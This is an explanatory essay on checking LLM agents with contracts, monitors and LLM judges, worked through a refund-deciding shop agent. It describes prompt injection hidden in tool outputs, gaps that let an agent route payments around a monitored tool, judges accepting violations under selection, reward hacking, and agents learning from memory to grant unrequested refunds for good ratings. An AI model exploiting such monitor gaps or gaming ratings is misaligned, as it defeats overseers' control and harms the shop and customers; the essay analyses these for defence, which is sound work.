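The monitor receives a call's token count only after the call has finished, so it can block the next call but can't stop the current one. A stricter monitor could block any call that could use more tokens than remain in the budget. For example, a call with a 20,000-token prompt and a reply limit of 10,000 tokens would need at least 30,000 tokens remaining. This rule enforces the limit exactly but leaves some of the budget unused.

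Ye and Tan ran 50 trials with three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) and found no violation of the delegation rule. The program checks that rule by adding up the budgets before work starts, so it is an easier test than keeping actual use within budget. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

The trials also provide little evidence about whether the reports were good. Language models graded them, and the scores varied much less with a contract, but mostly because one run without a contract failed completely. Excluding that run, the spread of scores without a contract was only 1.4 times the spread with one.

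A separate experiment used 70 programming problems, which gave an objective measure of quality. One agent wrote code and another tested it, for up to three rounds with a contract and up to six without. Average token use was 90% lower with a contract, at 3,461 tokens compared with 34,606. Agents with a contract solved 37 problems, and those without solved 42. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few problems, a real loss of quality is still quite possible.

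The savings must have come from the other limits, such as the cap on rounds, or from the reminders about the budget in the prompts. The reported average and variance imply that no contracted run used more than about 30,000 tokens, so the 50,000-token budget can't have produced the savings directly.

### The case for separate layers

Bensalem and colleagues use separate contracts for instructions, conditions and execution because, they argue, the evidence for each arrives at a different time. Before the care robot sets off, a checker can compare its plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, but it has no information yet about what is happening in Room 15. Sensors may then detect that a clinical procedure has begun there. The safety of the robot's movements can be checked only while it is moving. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, so a plan reaches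 the second check only if it has passed the first.

The probabilities combine by the chain rule:

P(all three hold) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given both)

With values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, the result is about 0.94. The rule does not require failures to be independent, which matters because components that share a model tend to fail together. But the second and third values must be conditional probabilities, measured on plans that passed the earlier layers.

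The argument shows that a system has to check at three different times, but not obviously that three separate components have to do the checking, since one monitor could run three times. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a monitor would contain the three layers implicitly. That makes the claim nearly true by definition, but the practical advice is still sound. A refund agent has no body, so it may not need the third layer, but a single check at the start would miss a valid approval being withdrawn before the payment runs.

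In the numerical example, the first layer limits the whole system's total to 0.95, however good the other two layers are. This is also the layer that has to judge whether a plan does what the user meant.

### When another model judges the meaning

If no formula defines the requirement, designers often ask a second language model whether the agent met it and use the answer as a proxy for what people would decide.

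Bhardwaj's target for agreement between the judge and a human expert was a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose 5% of replies break a rule and the judge also flags 5%. At that kappa, the judge misses about 24% of the violations, so about 1.2% of all replies are violations that pass. That may be acceptable in ordinary use, but best-of-n selection, in which a system picks the most pleasing of, say, ten replies that the judge has passed, could raise the share to about 12%, for example if the violations are promises of refunds that the agent wasn't allowed to give.

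Training a model on a judge's verdicts rewards replies that the judge wrongly accepts, just as training on a code verifier rewarded programs that met a contract without doing the task. It is safer to use the judge only for monitoring, not for training, and to have people regularly check a sample of the replies it passed as well as those it flagged.

ContrAgent's checks also rely partly on a language model, which helps translate written policies into formulas. People review the formulas before use, and an error in a formula stays in one place where they can find and correct it, whereas a judge can make a new mistake on every reply.

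### What the tool calls leave open

The refund contract restricts the agent's tool calls but not the content of its replies. An agent can follow every rule in the contract and still tell the customer that $50 is on its way, invent a reason for the lower amount, or refund someone who wasn't entitled to it. It could also get approval and then never pay.

In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that an agent's tools return. ContrAgent treated addresses and account numbers from such text as untrusted, and blocked calls that would send something to them unless the task required it. Across recorded runs of 22 models, it cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. This result depended on lists of legitimate recipients taken partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

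Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a stricter rule about tool calls wouldn't have stopped them. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to write what the attacker wanted in its reply. In the remaining 18%, the harmful call used only legitimate values, so the checker had nothing untrusted to flag.

Rules about calls also depend on what the monitor can observe. ContrAgent matches copied values but doesn't track information that the model has reworded, and it relies on the surrounding software to report every event. Its refund rule covers only the refund tool, so an agent that can also run shell commands and has the payment system's password could send the money another way without breaking the rule. Designers therefore have to write the rule to cover every way of making a payment, or remove the agent's access to all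 but one.

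## Reviewing a contract before relying on it: a worked example

A rule about tool calls can stop an agent from refunding more than $42, but it can't determine whether the customer was entitled to the refund. To cover entitlement, a shop needs a contract about the refund decisions themselves, and someone has to decide whether to rely on that contract. The shop in this example and all its figures are invented.

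A shop that sells online in Britain uses a language model to decide refunds. The model reads a customer's ticket and the order record, then grants a full refund, a partial refund or none. Its developers compare versions by the ratings customers leave afterwards. These ratings are a proxy for the true objective, which is to pay each customer exactly what the shop owes them. A reviewer who did not help build the system must accept or reject its contract.

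Ratings are a risky proxy because most people rate an agent well when it gives them money. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, and which then offers refunds that nobody requested. The researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models of the time took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. This shows that a model can pick up the habit from its memory, without further training. The figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in use, because the researchers wrote the histories themselves.

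### The contract in full

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Each ticket concerns one order, worth under £200 and delivered in Britain in the last 90 days. No kind of ticket is more than 1.5 times as common in use as in the tests. |
| Guarantee | The component makes a wrong refund decision on at most 1% of all tickets. A decision is wrong if it pays a customer who has no right to a refund, refuses one who has, or gets the amount wrong. |
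| Evidence | The component decided 600 independently drawn tickets. Two people graded each decision and found none wrong. |
| Monitor | Before any payment, ordinary code checks the order record against the assumption. It misses at most a tenth of the tickets that fall outside. |
| Fallback | A member of staff decides every flagged ticket, without seeing the component's answer. |
| Expiry | The contract lapses after six months, or as soon as anyone changes the model, its prompt, its memory, the way it selects answers, or the refund policy. |

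A strict contract would guarantee nothing about tickets outside its assumption. Errors on those tickets also harm the shop, so its 1% error limit covers every ticket, and the contract applies to the component and its monitor together.

### Adding up the failures

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, set out this kind of sum for a network that recognises stop signs. They add the failure rate from testing to the share of inputs that fall outside the tested conditions without anything detecting them. They count all of those inputs as failures, because nobody can test them representatively. For the refund component, the sum goes like this:

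1. The 600 test decisions included no errors, so by the 3/n rule the component fails on at most 0.5% of such tickets, with 95% confidence.
2. Live tickets differ from the tested ones by a density ratio of at most 1.5, which raises the limit to 0.75%.
3. About 2% of tickets fall outside the assumption, and the monitor misses a tenth of them. That adds 0.2%.
4. The total is 0.95%, so the contract passes.

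If the monitor instead misses a fifth of the outside tickets, the missed tickets add 0.4%, which brings the total to 1.15%, and the contract fails. The monitor can miss at most one in eight, so the reviewer should ask where the figure of a tenth comes from.

Kläs and colleagues question putting a number on detectors that judge whether an input looks unusual, since nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the tested conditions. They accept numbers for simple checks, such as using GPS to tell whether a car has left the country where its network was tested. The shop's monitor is a simple check of this kind. Nine in ten of last year's outside tickets could be identified from the order record. The others, such as complaints that covered two orders at once, could be identified only from the text, and the shop counts all of them as missed. This is a reasonable basis for the figure,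 as long as customers don't start combining their complaints more often.

The contract passes by only 0.05 percentage points, which is too small a margin. One wrong decision among the 600 would have raised the total to about 1.4%. The graders can also make mistakes, and Kläs and colleagues add the rate of labelling errors to the tested limit. In their example, a test on 100,000 images allows fewer than 149 failures if every label is right, but fewer than 64 if 0.1% of the labels are wrong. The shop's margin disappears if the graders overlook a wrong decision on one ticket in 3,000.

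A cautious reviewer would therefore ask for 400 more test tickets. With 1,000 tickets and no failures, the total falls to 0.65%, which allows for graders missing errors on about 0.2% of tickets.

### Picking the answer with the best predicted rating

The operator now wants the model to draft ten answers to each ticket and send the one with the highest predicted rating. Selection can make an answer up to ten times as likely as before, and the ticket mix can contribute another factor of 1.5, so the density ratio can reach 15. Multiplying the tested limit of 0.5% by 15 gives 7.5%, which exceeds the 1% in the guarantee.

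That is the worst case. Selection makes an answer 10·u⁹ times as likely, where u is the share of the model's answers to the same ticket that have lower predicted ratings. This factor is 10 at u = 1, about 4 at u = 0.9, and about 1/50 at the median, u = 0.5. Overpayments probably get high predicted ratings and wrongful refusals low ones, so selection would tend to make overpayments more common and wrongful refusals rarer.

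Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) found in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that the net effect can go either way for chatbot answers. They generated 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, removed those that a safety filter rejected, and picked the remaining answer with the highest predicted reward. A separate classifier judged whether the pick was unsafe. The unsafe share rose from 9.1% with a single answer to 13.4% with 256 under one reward model, but fell to 6.8% under another. The answers and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers.

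The shop therefore needs new tests with selection switched on. If 600 fresh tickets produce no wrong decisions among the selected answers, the tested limit is again 0.5%. If the shop relied on the worst-case ratio instead, it would need about 5,600 tickets without a failure under the old procedure to pass.

The operator may also want to know whether fewer drafts would work better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under certain conditions, average true quality has at most one turning point as the number of drafts grows. Measuring quality at a few draft counts could therefore show roughly where it peaks, but the final check needs tickets that weren't used to choose the count.

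### Whether the guarantee names the true objective

A component that refuses everyone would meet a guarantee that counted only wrongful payments, which is why this one counts wrongful refusals as well.

The graders also need to check that refund decisions respect customers' statutory rights, for example over faulty goods, as well as the shop's own terms. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. If the shop's policy is narrower than the law and the graders use only the policy, the component can pass every test while denying customers their rights.

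Graders may disagree even when they have the right documents. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 return requests built around ambiguous wording in Amazon's policy, such as "unused condition". Each has at least two defensible outcomes. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests disagreed substantially. The researchers chose ambiguous requests, so most real tickets are probably easier.

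The shop would do better to decide common ambiguities in advance, such as how much wear counts as use, and refer new ones to staff. If it instead counted a decision as wrong only when no defensible reading allows it, a component that seeks high ratings could settle every ambiguous case in the customer's favour without breaking the guarantee.

A contract may also omit a requirement that everyone took for granted. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. They suggest searching for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody would want. The refund contract allows two such outcomes, a correct refund that arrives three months late and a correct refusal with an invented reason. The reviewer should ask for a deadline and for a rule, like one in *trajectory-judge*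 (2026), that the refund agent may assert only what its observations support.

### Who can change the assumption

Ciliberto and colleagues sort the conditions behind a guarantee by how the parties deal with them. They can prove a condition, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk that it fails, or knowingly accept that risk. Applied to the refund contract, this might give:

| Condition | Who can change it | How the shop deals with it |
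|---|---|---|
| The monitor runs before every payment | Developers | Proof that the payment code can't run without the monitor's approval |
| Orders are British and under £200 | Managers, for example by opening a French site | The head of sales must tell the reviewer first |
| The model stays the same | The supplier | The supplier commits to a fixed version, and the system checks it at start-up |
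| The mix of tickets stays close to the tested one | Customers, and the component itself | Staff compare the mix every month |
| Customers don't learn new wording that misleads the model | Customers | The shop accepts the risk |

The supplier needs particular attention. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers may update a model without notice, so a system's owner can't assume it still runs the version that passed the tests.

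The component can change the mix of claims it receives, because generous refunds attract dishonest claims. If dishonest claims become more than 1.5 times as common as in the tests, the component has helped to violate an assumption of its own contract. The monthly comparison should therefore record why the mix changed as well as how much.

The shop also needs a rule for failures that happen before an assumption is broken. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held at every step up to that failure. An overpayment in March therefore still counts if the ticket mix leaves the agreed range in April, whereas ContrAgent's final verdict would not have counted it.

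### Which failures other parts share

The component, the monitor and the graders all read the order record. If the record shows the wrong delivery date, the component may refuse a valid claim, the monitor may let the ticket through, and the graders may mark the refusal as correct. More test tickets wouldn't reveal this error, so the shop has to compare a sample of its records with the courier's.

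Replacing the human graders with a language model could add another shared failure. In the DRIP-R experiments, a model's decisions matched across repeated runs more often than they matched other models' decisions. Borkakoty and colleagues didn't have models check their own decisions, but a grader that uses the same model as the component would probably interpret an ambiguous policy the same way.

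Staff can also make the same errors as the component. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers who rely on a human fallback to account for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer. Staff in the example therefore decide flagged tickets without seeing the component's answer.

A component can also meet its own contract while causing another part to fail. Damera and colleagues study a warehouse robot whose perception is accurate only while the robot turns slowly. The controller's written task may omit this limit, and tests with idealised stand-ins for the other parts can't reveal the omission because the stand-ins have no such limits. The shop could have the same problem if its fraud check assumes at most one refund per order and the component splits some refunds into two payments. The fraud check could then block the second payment, even though each decision might be correct.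 The reviewer should collect the assumptions of every part that receives the component's output and add them to the component's guarantee.

### How the review fits into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) divides this argument into modules based on the system's contracts. Each component has a module containing the argument that its guarantee holds if its assumptions do. Separate linking modules show that each assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from the assumptions of the whole system.

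In the shop's safety case, the refund module would contain the tests and the sum. One linking module would show that the order system's records meet the refund component's assumptions. The module for the whole support service would assume at most 1% wrong refund decisions, and a second linking module would show that the refund contract guarantees this limit. If the shop replaced the model but kept the contract, only the refund module would need new evidence.

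This structure doesn't establish that 1% is the right limit. The template in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) derives a component's target from a hazard analysis of the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues treat the choice of requirement as an explicit assumption of the component's case and leave its justification to the case for the whole system.

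If the shop handles 20,000 tickets a month, a 1% error rate means 200 wrong decisions. If all of them are overpayments of £30, they cost £6,000. If they are wrongful refusals, the shop may be breaking consumer law, for which the CMA's guidance mentions fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The analysis of the whole service might therefore include a separate limit of 0.2% for wrongful refusals. The existing evidence can't support that limit. The outside tickets that the monitor misses could alone account for the full 0.2%, so the shop would need a better monitor as well as more tests.
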